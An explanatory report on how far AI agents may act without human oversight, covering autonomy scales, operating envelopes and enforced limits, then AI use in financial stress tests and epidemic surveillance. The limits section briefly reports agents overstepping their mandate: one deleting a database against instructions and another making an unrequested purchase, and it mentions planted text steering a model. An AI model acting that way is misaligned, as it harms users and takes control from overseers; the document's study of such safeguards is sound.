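# Evaluating and limiting autonomous AI systems before they control critical equipment or trade

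## What does it mean for an AI system to act without human oversight?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a database or the control program of a machine. A chatbot leaves the user to act on its answer, whereas an agent can edit the file or send the payment itself. Companies already sell agents for office work, programming and web browsing, and connecting a model to other tools would let it run a pump, order a laboratory experiment or trade on a market.

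Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what a system does, before or while it acts. A system acts without oversight when nobody can do any of these in time. Most real cases lie in between. A person may approve every step, approve only payments, or approve nothing but still be able to shut the system down. Calling a system "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless we also know which actions it can take without human involvement, and within what limits.

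### How an agent works

Take a water utility that connects a model to a pumping station. Around the model sits a program that engineers call a harness, and the two run in a cycle:

1. The harness sends the model a goal (keep the reservoir between 60% and 80% full), some standing instructions, a list of tools and the latest sensor readings.
2. The model outputs text. Part of it names a tool and the values to pass to it, for instance a speed of 70% for pump 3.
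3. The harness reads that text and calls the tool, presenting a credential: a password, key or token that the pump controller recognises.
4. The controller accepts or refuses the command, and the harness adds the result to what the model receives next.

The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer, the harness reaches a limit on time or steps, or a person stops it. The model can affect the pump only through the harness, the credential and the controller, and somebody could put a check at each of these points. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list similar parts in their joint guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, each agent has its own model, inputs, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and outputs.

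The number of times the cycle runs matters for oversight. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own coding agent and agents built by its customers, found that the coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. One likely reason, Anthropic suggests, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

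### Capability, access, permission and autonomy

A utility can set up the same AI model at a pumping station in three ways. The model can draft a command, which an operator then types into the control panel. It can send the command to the operator's screen, and the controller carries it out once the operator confirms. Or it can send the command straight to the controller, which speeds up the pump before anyone has looked at the command.

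Capability is what a system can do when it has the means and the task. It is the same in all three set-ups, since the same model works out the same command. Technical access is what the agent's credential lets it do. With a read-only credential, it cannot operate the pump, however good its drafts are. Permission is what the utility authorises the system to do in this deployment, whatever its capability. Allowed autonomy is how far the system may act before a person must approve, review or intervene. The utility changes this when it moves from drafting to approval to execution.

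The dangerous mismatch is when an agent has more access than it is permitted to use. Suppose an engineer gives the drafting agent a full-access credential because that was quicker to configure. Nothing then stops the agent from running the pump, even though it is only authorized to draft.

Permission also depends on place and time, even when capability stays the same. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a system that can work autonomously in a warehouse but is not thereby authorised to work with the same autonomy in a care home. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that the grounds for a permission can disappear even if the agent has not changed. A firm may have evaluated a trading agent on assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the evaluation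 no longer justifies letting the agent trade alone, even though its model and credentials are the same. Human staff often have more access than they should use, but Shajari points out that supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing their jobs restrain them. Software has no direct equivalent for much of this, so permissions have to do more to restrain it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different categories: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is the intended use together with the environment, so transcribing archives for an army is a different context from working inside its targeting system. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the means to run code, which makes them close to technical access. Permissions are the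 authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it can't reach the site.

Stix and colleagues chose these three because an organisation can set them now. A utility, for example, can decide today whether a credential includes write access, whereas researchers disagree about which capabilities would let a system escape human control, and at what threshold. On permissions, they mainly recommend the security rule of least privilege, which means granting only what the task needs. They acknowledge that restrictions also make a system less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen them. They tell decision-makers to weigh how much oversight is lost with each new permission, but they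 offer no scale for how closely a person should monitor the system.

### Two scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines levels of autonomy by what remains for the user to do. It argues that autonomy is a design decision, using the example of one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, that is asked to help a person understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the person plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At a middle level, the agent plans the research and consults the person about what to read more deeply. At the highest level, the agent delivers a finished report, and the person can only read logs or use an emergency off-switch.

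*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), is written for reviewers inside a large company who must decide what to let an agent do. It uses two scales, C1 to C5 for capability and A1 to A5 for allowed autonomy. The reviewer rates the system's capability, which fixes the highest autonomy level available, and then chooses a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

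| Level | User's role (L1–L5) | Allowed autonomy (A1–A5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator: plans and decides, with help from the agent on request | "Hands on": the agent does one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work with the agent | "Instructions on": the agent only advises, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: gives direction and preferences while the agent plans and acts | "Eyes on": the agent acts, subject to approval, a way to reverse the action, or some mitigation |
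| 4 | Approver: clears blockers and signs off consequential actions | "Mind on": people set goals and limits beforehand and approve no single action |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and holds an off-switch | "Mind off": people set policy, and the agent decides within it |

The levels in the two columns don't match, and the difference matters most in the fourth row. An agent that runs the pumping station but waits for the operator to confirm each consequential command is at L4 on one scale and A3 on the other. Without that confirmation, it moves to A4 and past L4, but doesn't quite reach L5. This is because Zheng and colleagues keep people available for exceptions at A4, while Feng and colleagues allow an L5 user no input beyond the off switch. "A level 4 system" could therefore mean one that needs an operator's approval for each consequential command, or one that issues those commands without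 approval.

They also disagree about whether a system's capability limits its autonomy. Zheng and colleagues think it does, so a C1 system, which only returns results when called, can go no higher than A1. Feng and colleagues treat the two as independent, and describe an agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background. The ExxonMobil paper also allows that a less capable system might get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with its own limit. Feng and colleagues seem right about narrow jobs, since float switches have run pumps unattended for generations without any ability to reason. The limit makes more sense for open-ended work, where a system that cannot plan should not be choosing the steps.

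The scales also differ on reversibility. Zheng and colleagues build it into A3, contrasting a change to a code repository, which a programmer can undo, with control commands for an industrial chemical process, which they count as irreversible. The L scale has no such condition. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the L scale for regulated settings, treats reversibility as depending on the tool and the cost of rolling back, not on who approved the action. That is probably the cleaner treatment, because if a command bursts a pipe, an operator's approval does not make the damage reversible.

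Feng and colleagues let the term "user" include another AI agent, so the approver at L4 could be a program. Anyone who wants human oversight has to specify it separately.

ExxonMobil runs two systems one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates C4, but the company holds it at A3 because unsupervised repairs can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but stays at A2, where it only advises, because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment in a well. Both accounts come from the company, and Zheng and colleagues leave a broader evaluation of the scheme to future work.

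Commercial products rarely stay at one level. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the L scale to 30 widely used agents, using public documents rather than testing the products. They placed browser agents at L4 to L5 and found that a single chat product could range from L1 in ordinary conversation to L5 in a research mode. They found documentation of a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four agents that ran autonomously.

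Users also change how much oversight a system gets. New users of Anthropic's coding agent automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and after about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work, which is plausible for programmers, who can undo most edits. Across agents run by Anthropic's customers, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the company's own model made those classifications, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to agents that control physical equipment such as pumps.

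### The operating envelope

An operating envelope states in writing which actions a system may take, within what limits, under what conditions and for how long. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for turning an organisation's aims and obligations into a technical design, treats the envelope as the authoritative record and any level as a summary of it. The main fields follow, with invented entries for the pumping station.

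| Field | What it fixes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | What the agent may do, may not do, and may do only with approval | Change the speed of pumps 1 to 3; never open the relief valve; ask before a shutdown |
| Accounts | The accounts, data, tools and outside parties within its reach | This station's controller and no other |
| Amounts | Ceilings on the size of actions and the use of resources | At most a 10-point change in speed per hour |
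| Duration | When the mandate ends | Thirty days |
| Escalation | When the agent must hand over to a person | Two sensors disagree |
| Revocation | How and when the authority ends early | The duty engineer cancels the credential |

The organisation has to judge the envelope as a whole, including simultaneous actions and their combined exposure. Six hourly increases of ten percentage points each would satisfy the amount limit above but still take a pump from 40% to full speed by the end of the shift, so the utility would also need an absolute ceiling on pump speed.

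Revoking permission can fail to stop an order that has already been approved. Shajari describes an order that is approved under one limit and then waits in a queue while the limit drops. If nothing checks the order again when it takes effect, the old approval still counts.

Cuneo and colleagues summarise the envelope on another scale, from 0 to 4, on which the three pump set-ups would score 1 (recommend), 2 (act with approval) and 3 (bounded autonomy). An organisation may narrow an envelope as a protective measure, but it needs a new decision to widen one. How a system should earn or lose authority is a separate question. Cuneo and colleagues use a fictional bank as their worked example and acknowledge that they have not validated the method empirically.

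### Instructed and enforced limits

A limit can be an instruction to the model or a check in a component that the model cannot change. An instruction never to exceed 80% speed makes the forbidden command less likely but still possible, because the model may misinterpret the instruction or follow contrary text that an attacker has planted in a document. A controller that rejects any value above 80% does so whatever the model outputs, provided the agent has no credential to alter or bypass the controller. Stix and colleagues describe an agent that deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code, and report that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In Cuneo and colleagues' fictional bank, the payment service compares the payee, amount and date with what the client approved, and the agent has no credential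 to bypass the comparison. A separate screening model, such as the one Anthropic uses to block actions like deleting remote copies of code after a vague request to "clean up old branches", is a weaker kind of enforcement because it can misjudge. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want independent enforcement of consequential prohibitions wherever feasible. Such enforcement requires somebody to state the limit in a form that a machine can check, and Shajari warns that many social and ethical requirements cannot be stated that way. Industrial plants and financial markets each have their own mechanisms for enforcing the limits that can.

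### Evaluate, extend, enforce

One proposal combines three safeguards for AI systems that would control critical equipment or trade without a person approving each action. First, the system is evaluated by a body that neither built it nor profits from its approval. The operator then expands the system's permissions in stages as evidence accumulates, and reduces them when the system fails. Components that the system cannot alter also keep it within set operating limits. In principle, each safeguard helps compensate for gaps in the others. Evaluators can test only the conditions they think of, the early stages reveal some of the remaining conditions while the stakes are low, and the enforced limits cap the damage from problems missed in both.

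Feng and colleagues propose that third parties issue autonomy certificates, which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a new tool can invalidate the certificate. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, the joint cybersecurity guidance recommends deploying agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. Independent testing of products on sale is still uncommon, or at least seldom made public. Staufer and colleagues found it documented for three of the 30 agents they studied.

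## How could AI models be used in financial stress tests?

One proposed use of capable AI models is in financial stress tests, which estimate how banks or markets would withstand a severe hypothetical shock. Regulators began testing banks regularly after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* page now lists tests for banks, insurers and clearing houses, market-wide exercises, and tests of how firms cope with technical disruption. A typical bank test covers a severe recession. FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test* describes a test of the seven largest UK lenders. Its scenario, which was not a forecast, combined deep recessions at home and abroad with large falls in asset prices and higher interest rates.

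### A worked example

Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything, and a risky loan counts for more than a safe one in risk-weighted assets.

| Stage | Loss | Capital left | Capital ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shock | – | 12 | 12% |
| Borrowers default and asset prices fall | 4 | 8 | 8% |
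| Other firms' forced sales lower prices again | 1.5 | 6.5 | 6.5% |

The last row covers firms that need cash quickly, perhaps because a lender has demanded repayment. They sell bonds, the price drops, and our bank loses money because it holds the same bonds, even though it has sold nothing.

The example holds risk-weighted assets constant at 100. In practice they would change, because write-offs reduce them while a recession makes the remaining loans riskier, which increases them. If they rose to 110, the final ratio would be 5.9%.

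If the pass mark were 7%, the bank would pass if we counted only its direct losses, but fail once we included the forced sales. Staff can estimate the loss of 4 largely from the bank's own loans and investments. The further 1.5 depends on what other firms decide to do, which is much harder to know. For this reason, the Bank of England runs system-wide exploratory scenarios. Oakes explains in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that these examine how the behaviour of banks and other financial firms might interact to amplify a shock.

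AI could play three roles in this example, and they are easy to confuse. Staff might use an AI model to design the recession that costs the bank 4, or to write the code that calculates the loss. They might use AI agents to simulate the other firms and estimate the 1.5. Or the failure of an AI system could replace the recession as the shock, and the test would then not need to use AI.

### AI that designs or runs the test

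In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that AI should transform how central banks do their own work. It might transform at least three tasks in stress testing.

Scenario generation means writing a story about the economy and turning it into numbers. Designers might start with a blocked shipping route and work out how energy prices, inflation, interest rates and unemployment would change over several years. A language model could quickly draft many such stories, including combinations of events that the designers had not considered. They would then have to use an economic model to check that the numbers are consistent with each other.

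Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes SPOT, an indicator in a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper. SPOT uses AI to analyse millions of financial news reports and rate the severity and probability of possible trigger events. These ratings could help designers choose which triggers to include in scenarios, but SPOT doesn't estimate how a trigger would affect a particular bank, and it depends on journalists having already written about the danger. Crises are also infrequent and each one is unique (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), so any AI model has few past cases to learn from, and they may not resemble the next crisis.

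Reverse stress testing starts from a failure and searches for a shock that would cause it. If the pass mark is again 7% and forced sales always add 1.5 to every 4 of direct losses, the bank fails once its total losses exceed 5, which happens when direct losses exceed about 3.6. A test that ignored forced sales would put the breaking point at direct losses of 5 and overstate the bank's safety.

An AI system could propose combinations of recession, interest rates and falling prices, and run each one through a bank's loss model to find those that would make the bank fail. Many combinations would produce the same loss, so the system would also need to measure how plausible each one is and keep the most plausible. It could mistake a flaw in the loss model, such as a formula that stops working when interest rates are negative, for a weakness in the bank. A good way to test the system would be to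 plant known weaknesses in a fictional bank, then count how many it finds and how many false ones it reports.

Language models can also write or translate the code for loss models. Mistakes in this code can be hard to notice. For example, code that leaves out loans the bank has promised but not yet paid out would still produce a believable capital ratio. To catch such mistakes, staff can run the old and new versions on the same portfolio and try cases with known answers, such as the 6.5% above.

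For all these tasks, the AI model only needs permission to read data and draft results, like the agent at the pumping station that drafts a command for an operator to type in. The harm would come later, if managers or supervisors relied on a wrong result.

### Agents that stand in for investors

Estimating the 1.5 requires an assumption about how other firms would react, and AI agents are one way to generate those reactions. *Ex Machina* (2025) studied a simple case. The paper, by Anand, Kazinnik and other economists at the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank), the ECB, Stanford University and the University of Naples Federico II, examined how AI investors would behave if they replaced people. It did not try to imitate human investors.

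In their game, 50 investors each hold one share in a fund. Twenty of them never move. The other 30 each decide whether to redeem their share now, for a certain payment of 1, or stay until the fund's investments mature. To pay those who leave, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, so each payment of 1 uses up assets worth 1.25. Those who stay share what is left:

payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

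W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ (theta) is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 investors do, and only 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. It makes sense to stay if you expect the others to stay, and to redeem if you expect more than 20 of them to redeem.

An investor does better to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when θ is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values there are two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and one in which everyone redeems. In either one, no investor could gain by switching alone. Economists use the same structure to explain bank runs.

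Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program stores a value for redeeming and a value for staying. It is not given the payoff formula, but after each round it moves the value of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Each of the 25 training runs lasted 500,000 rounds, and the programs experimented less as each run went on.

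The other investors were language models, all copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025. Each copy received the formula in its instructions and decided once, without practice. The researchers ran this three times and used another language model to classify the assumptions about other investors in each copy's written reasoning.

| What investors face | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
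| --- | --- | --- |
| All see θ, and the return is certain | All switch from redeeming to staying at about θ = 0.56 | All redeem below 0.5 and all stay above about 0.77, but they split in between |
| All see θ, but the fund may default | Redemptions stop only at about θ = 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each sees a private estimate of θ, wrong by up to 0.05 | More redemptions than theory predicts, with a lasting split | Close to what theory predicts |

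The Q-learning investors' switching point in the first row is the level of θ at which staying and redeeming pay the same for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by coin toss.

The language models made different choices even though they had identical instructions and the researchers had set randomness to its minimum. Small numerical differences between runs were enough to change the models' reasoning. Some copies stayed because they assumed that the others would settle on the best joint outcome. Others redeemed because they assumed that everyone would play safe, gave equal odds to both actions, or planned for the worst case. Anand and colleagues do not regard this as faulty reasoning, since the game gives no basis for choosing among these assumptions.

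Default risk produced the most worrying result. In this version, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average return is the same as before. At θ = 0.8, the Q-learning investors redeemed for 1, although staying pays about 1.05 on average even if all 29 others leave.

This happens because each default pays nothing and, under the learning rule, cuts the program's stored value of staying by a tenth. If that value starts at 1.6, five defaults in a row lower it to about 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then redeems, so it rarely encounters the good outcomes that would correct its estimate. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too.

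Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers raised the payout in a default from 0 to 0.75 while keeping the average return the same, the switching point fell by about 20 percentage points. Slower learning only delayed the run. When the researchers let the fund run out of cash, which made redeeming risky too, redemptions continued up to about θ = 0.95.

The language models compared average payoffs, so default risk hardly affected them. They generally identified the correct break-even point, such as 20 redemptions at θ = 0.6. Private estimates also made them more consistent. In one round at θ = 0.55, all 30 copies assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates differed.

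*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the ECB, states that all Q-learning investors redeem even when the economy is strong. That result depends on default risk, without which they all stayed invested when economic strength was above 0.56. The summary also describes these investors as unresponsive to private estimates, whereas the working paper found that noisier estimates increased redemptions but prevented investors from all acting the same way.

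The experiments give good reason not to treat "AI investors" as one group in a stress test. With the same goal and in the same market, one kind of program produced a run and the other produced disagreement. The sizes of these effects are less informative because the game has one fund and one decision, and the researchers used a single language model and never mixed the two kinds of investor.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and investing but kept the payoffs the same, fewer language models redeemed. The researchers suspect that training makes these models more cautious when the subject is money. A supervisor who used such agents to estimate the 1.5 could change the result by rewording the prompt.

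### The Bank of England's work on herding

Herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at once, enlarges price movements. If AI agents all sold the same bonds together and raised the loss from forced sales in our example from 1.5 to 3, the bank would end with a capital ratio of 5%.

Firms do not yet seem to have created this risk on a large scale. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes little evidence that they use advanced AI in core trading and investment. One reason is that firms consider these systems too hard to interpret and predict. But the committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, expected the danger to grow, potentially fast, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. It worried that a firm could gain from deploying an agent while everyone else bore part of the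 cost of sharper price movements.

In an April 2026 letter, Breeden told members of parliament that the Bank was running simulations with international counterparts. The tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to a report on the letter carried by the broadcaster CNA. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*, the researchers want to find the conditions under which agents' trades become correlated, and whether agents with different objectives would herd less. An agent's objective might, for instance, penalize selling into a falling market. Firms would find it hard to keep such a penalty voluntarily, because a firm whose agent held back would lose money if the others sold.

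The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that by June the Bank was working on this with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The work also covers market-wide trading halts. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and considered agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

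The fund experiments suggest that firms using the same model will not necessarily herd. Copies of the same language model, given the same information, disagreed when the right choice depended on what others would do and agreed otherwise. The Q-learning investors moved together until each received slightly different information. A useful simulation therefore has to vary the agents' information as well as their design.

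### Would simulated agents behave like traders in a crisis?

One objection to using these simulations in a stress test is that the agents may behave nothing like traders in a crisis. How much this matters depends on whom the agents represent. They have to match what people do if they stand in for human traders, but if they stand in for AI investors, as Anand and colleagues intended, they have to match the AI systems that firms actually use.

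There is some encouraging evidence that AI models can imitate human investors in calm conditions. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues asked 1,272 people and 1,350 AI-generated investors to rate stocks, bonds and cash. By default, the AI answers over-represented the preferences of young people with high incomes. This bias disappeared when the researchers gave each AI investor a demographic profile, and the AI investors gave similar reasons to the human ones. But the survey didn't test whether AI models can imitate how people decide what to sell while prices are collapsing.

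Traders in a crisis often have to sell because a lender demands repayment, clients withdraw money, or an internal rule requires it. An agent told only to maximise its return faces none of these pressures. In the experiment with private estimates, the language models also knew exactly how the estimates were distributed, and some recognised the problem as a standard one from game theory. Their good performance may not carry over to a crisis, when nobody has a payoff formula or knows the rules of the market.

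Validation would need to use a real episode of market stress. The 2008 crisis is a poor choice for a language model, because the model's training text probably includes many accounts of who sold what. An episode after the model's training ended would be better, such as the Middle East conflict of early 2026 for models trained before it. During that conflict, hedge funds sold positions that many of them shared and cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England.

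Researchers could give agents the funds' positions, borrowing limits and available news from the day before the conflict, and record the agents' predictions before comparing them with the outcome. The agents should predict which funds sold and when, since they could get total sales right by luck. They should also beat a simple rule, such as "each fund sells when its borrowing exceeds a fixed multiple of its capital", because agents that only match the rule add nothing. The researchers would need to repeat the test with different models and differently worded instructions, and report the full range of results.

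Even success would leave the agents unproven in a panic, because markets kept functioning in March 2026. The Bank's system-wide exercises, which examine how participating firms would respond to a hypothetical shock, offer another comparison. However, firms may not do in a crisis what they said they would.

The best way to test AI investors is to run the simulation with the same agents that firms deploy, giving them the same instructions, tools and limits. Few such agents seem to exist yet in core trading. Anand and colleagues want regulators to require firms to disclose which types of AI they use and how they trained them. Without that information, nobody could build a realistic population of agents.

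Until somebody does this validation, simulated agents seem useful mainly for suggesting patterns of selling that would hurt a bank. The bank can calculate the damage from such a pattern without trusting the agents to predict whether it will happen. On present evidence, I would not be comfortable with a supervisor using them to set a bank's capital requirements.

### An AI failure as the shock

Regulators can also test the financial system against trouble that AI causes. The simplest scenario is a fall in AI companies' share prices, which could happen without any AI system malfunctioning. In July 2026 the Bank of England estimated that a sharp market correction of this kind could reduce UK GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*. The Bank's current system-wide exercise, which covers private markets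 such as lending by investment funds, already includes a fall in AI valuations as part of a wider global shock.

The Bank of England's next exercise may go further and test the effects of turmoil caused by AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story from October, cites an unnamed person who said this was among the options, and two others who said the Bank had made no decision and had potential alternatives. An exercise on AI could cover a collapse in valuations, a wave of cyberattacks, or trading agents that all sell at once, and only the last would need a model of how agents behave.

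The Bank's plans for cyberattacks are firmer. In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank and the Treasury warned in a joint statement that the most capable AI models could already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of these models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

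The Bank will therefore include a scenario involving these models in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services. In a separate exercise in December 2026, the financial authorities will rehearse how they coordinate when several AI-related incidents happen at once. The 2026 stress test covers the failure of a cloud computing provider, and the Bank expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, participation is voluntary and the Bank will invite all systemically important firms in rotation.

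These tests measure how quickly a bank can restore a disabled service, and whether customers and other banks can manage until then, which the capital example leaves out. A bank with a capital ratio of 12% can still be unable to make payments if an attack disables its systems, and more capital would not bring them back. Business Quarter describes the 2027 scenario as centring on sophisticated cyber incidents. But if a bank's own agent made thousands of unauthorised payments, its systems would still be working, and the bank would first have to notice that the payments were wrong.

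## How could AI models help prepare for epidemics?

Health authorities could use AI models before and during an epidemic, when they have to detect outbreaks, estimate how many people will need hospital care, choose measures to slow the spread, and get supplies and staff to the right places.

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | Who acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting unusual signals | News reports, case counts, laboratory results, search queries | An alert for one disease in one place | Local health staff, who investigate |
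| Forecasting cases and hospital demand | Weekly counts, sometimes also virus genomes and policy documents | A range of likely admissions for each of the next few weeks | Hospital and health-system managers |
| Comparing interventions | A simulated population, facts about the disease, the measures under consideration | Estimated infections under each measure | Ministers and public health officials |
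| Planning stocks and staff | Forecasts, current stocks, staff numbers, travel times | A proposed allocation | Managers who buy supplies and assign staff |

A 2025 perspective in *Nature* by Moritz Kraemer of the University of Oxford and colleagues also covers predicting which new variants might arise and whether a virus is likely to jump between species, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. The four tasks in the table are closer to everyday practice, and the evidence is much better for detection and forecasting than for the other two.

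### Detecting unusual signals

Outbreaks are usually discovered when a clinician or laboratory reports an infection to the local health department. Surveillance in the United States lags one to two weeks behind events, according to *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks* (Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues, 2026). AI models can look for earlier signs in sources outside this reporting chain, such as local newspapers.

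The World Health Organization (WHO) leads Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that analyses large volumes of public information in near real time. More than 110 member states and about 30 organisations use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO added AI functions in a new version in October 2025, but these adoption figures don't measure how well those functions detect outbreaks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which helped to build the system, is cautious about such tools. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes exploratory research in which AI pulled together scattered outbreak reports faster than people could by hand.

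BEACON, a programme at Boston University, uses AI to search for early signs of outbreaks, which trained staff verify before the programme tells local officials or the public. Its analysts work in 13 countries and cover 21 languages. It reported more than a thousand outbreaks in its first year, according to Boston 25 News' *‘Translates into lives saved’* (2026). To judge how well the AI works, we would also need to know how many of its signals the staff rejected and how many outbreaks it missed.

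Search queries are another early source of information, but their record is mixed. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. It greatly overestimated the 2012–13 season, and Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

From August 2024 through the following winter, Garrido-Garcia and colleagues ran a live system in all 50 US states to monitor flu-like illness and hospital admissions for flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The system combined search trends with official data. It detected 98.0% of outbreak onsets, on average about five weeks ahead, and 97.0% of peaks, about two weeks ahead. More than 82% of its alerts were correct. The live test is strong evidence because the system had to raise each alert before anyone knew what would happen. But these illnesses return every winter, which makes them easier to anticipate than a new disease.

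*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that collects new official figures, chooses among more than 30 forecasting models, assigns a risk level and writes a report. For a disease with a long record, the agent labels the situation "critical" if the latest count is at or above the 90th percentile of past counts, or if the forecast exceeds the highest count on record.

This rule would produce many alerts. If a disease fluctuated around a constant level, about one week in ten would meet the first condition. Across 50 such diseases, EpiGuard would label about five of them critical in a typical week, in every region it monitored. For a seasonal disease, the critical weeks would mostly fall in a normal winter peak.

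When a disease has little or no record, EpiGuard uses a language model to set the risk level from published information. This includes new diseases, so the system's least predictable part handles the most important cases. Wei and colleagues report improvements of 9.68% on Chinese data and 14.04% on US data over the best competing systems, but these figures measure the accuracy of forecasts, not of warnings.

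### How many alerts would be false?

Suppose a detection system assesses each of a country's roughly 190 districts every week, which gives about 10,000 district-weeks a year. Real outbreaks occur in 10 of them. The system raises an alert in 90% of the district-weeks with an outbreak (its sensitivity) and raises no alert in 99% of those without one (its specificity).

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
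| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 alerts are correct, so about 11 in 12 are wrong. The system is rarely wrong about any one district-week, but there are so many district-weeks without an outbreak that false alerts in 1% of them far outnumber the real outbreaks.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how common outbreaks are. If 500 of the 10,000 district-weeks had an outbreak, the same system would raise 450 true alerts and 95 false ones, so 83% of its alerts would be correct. Garrido-Garcia and colleagues found a similar share for winter illnesses, which reach every state each year. An authority should not expect the same reliability from a system that monitors for rare outbreaks.

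Whether 100 false alerts are too many depends on what happens after each alert. If an alert prompts a check, the country has about two a week to follow up. Suppose each check takes one person a day to telephone clinics and arrange laboratory tests. The authority would then spend 109 working days a year to catch nine outbreaks early, which seems worthwhile. Wei and colleagues report that China's national alert system already works this way, automatically generating warnings from case reports, which local staff then verify and investigate.

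If each alert instead closed schools and markets for two weeks, the false alerts would cause 200 district-weeks of needless closures. Alerts could also occupy scarce medical teams. If the country had five mobile teams and each alert sent one away for four weeks, the 109 alerts would require 436 team-weeks, but the five teams could provide only 260 in a year. Every team might then be busy elsewhere when a real outbreak began.

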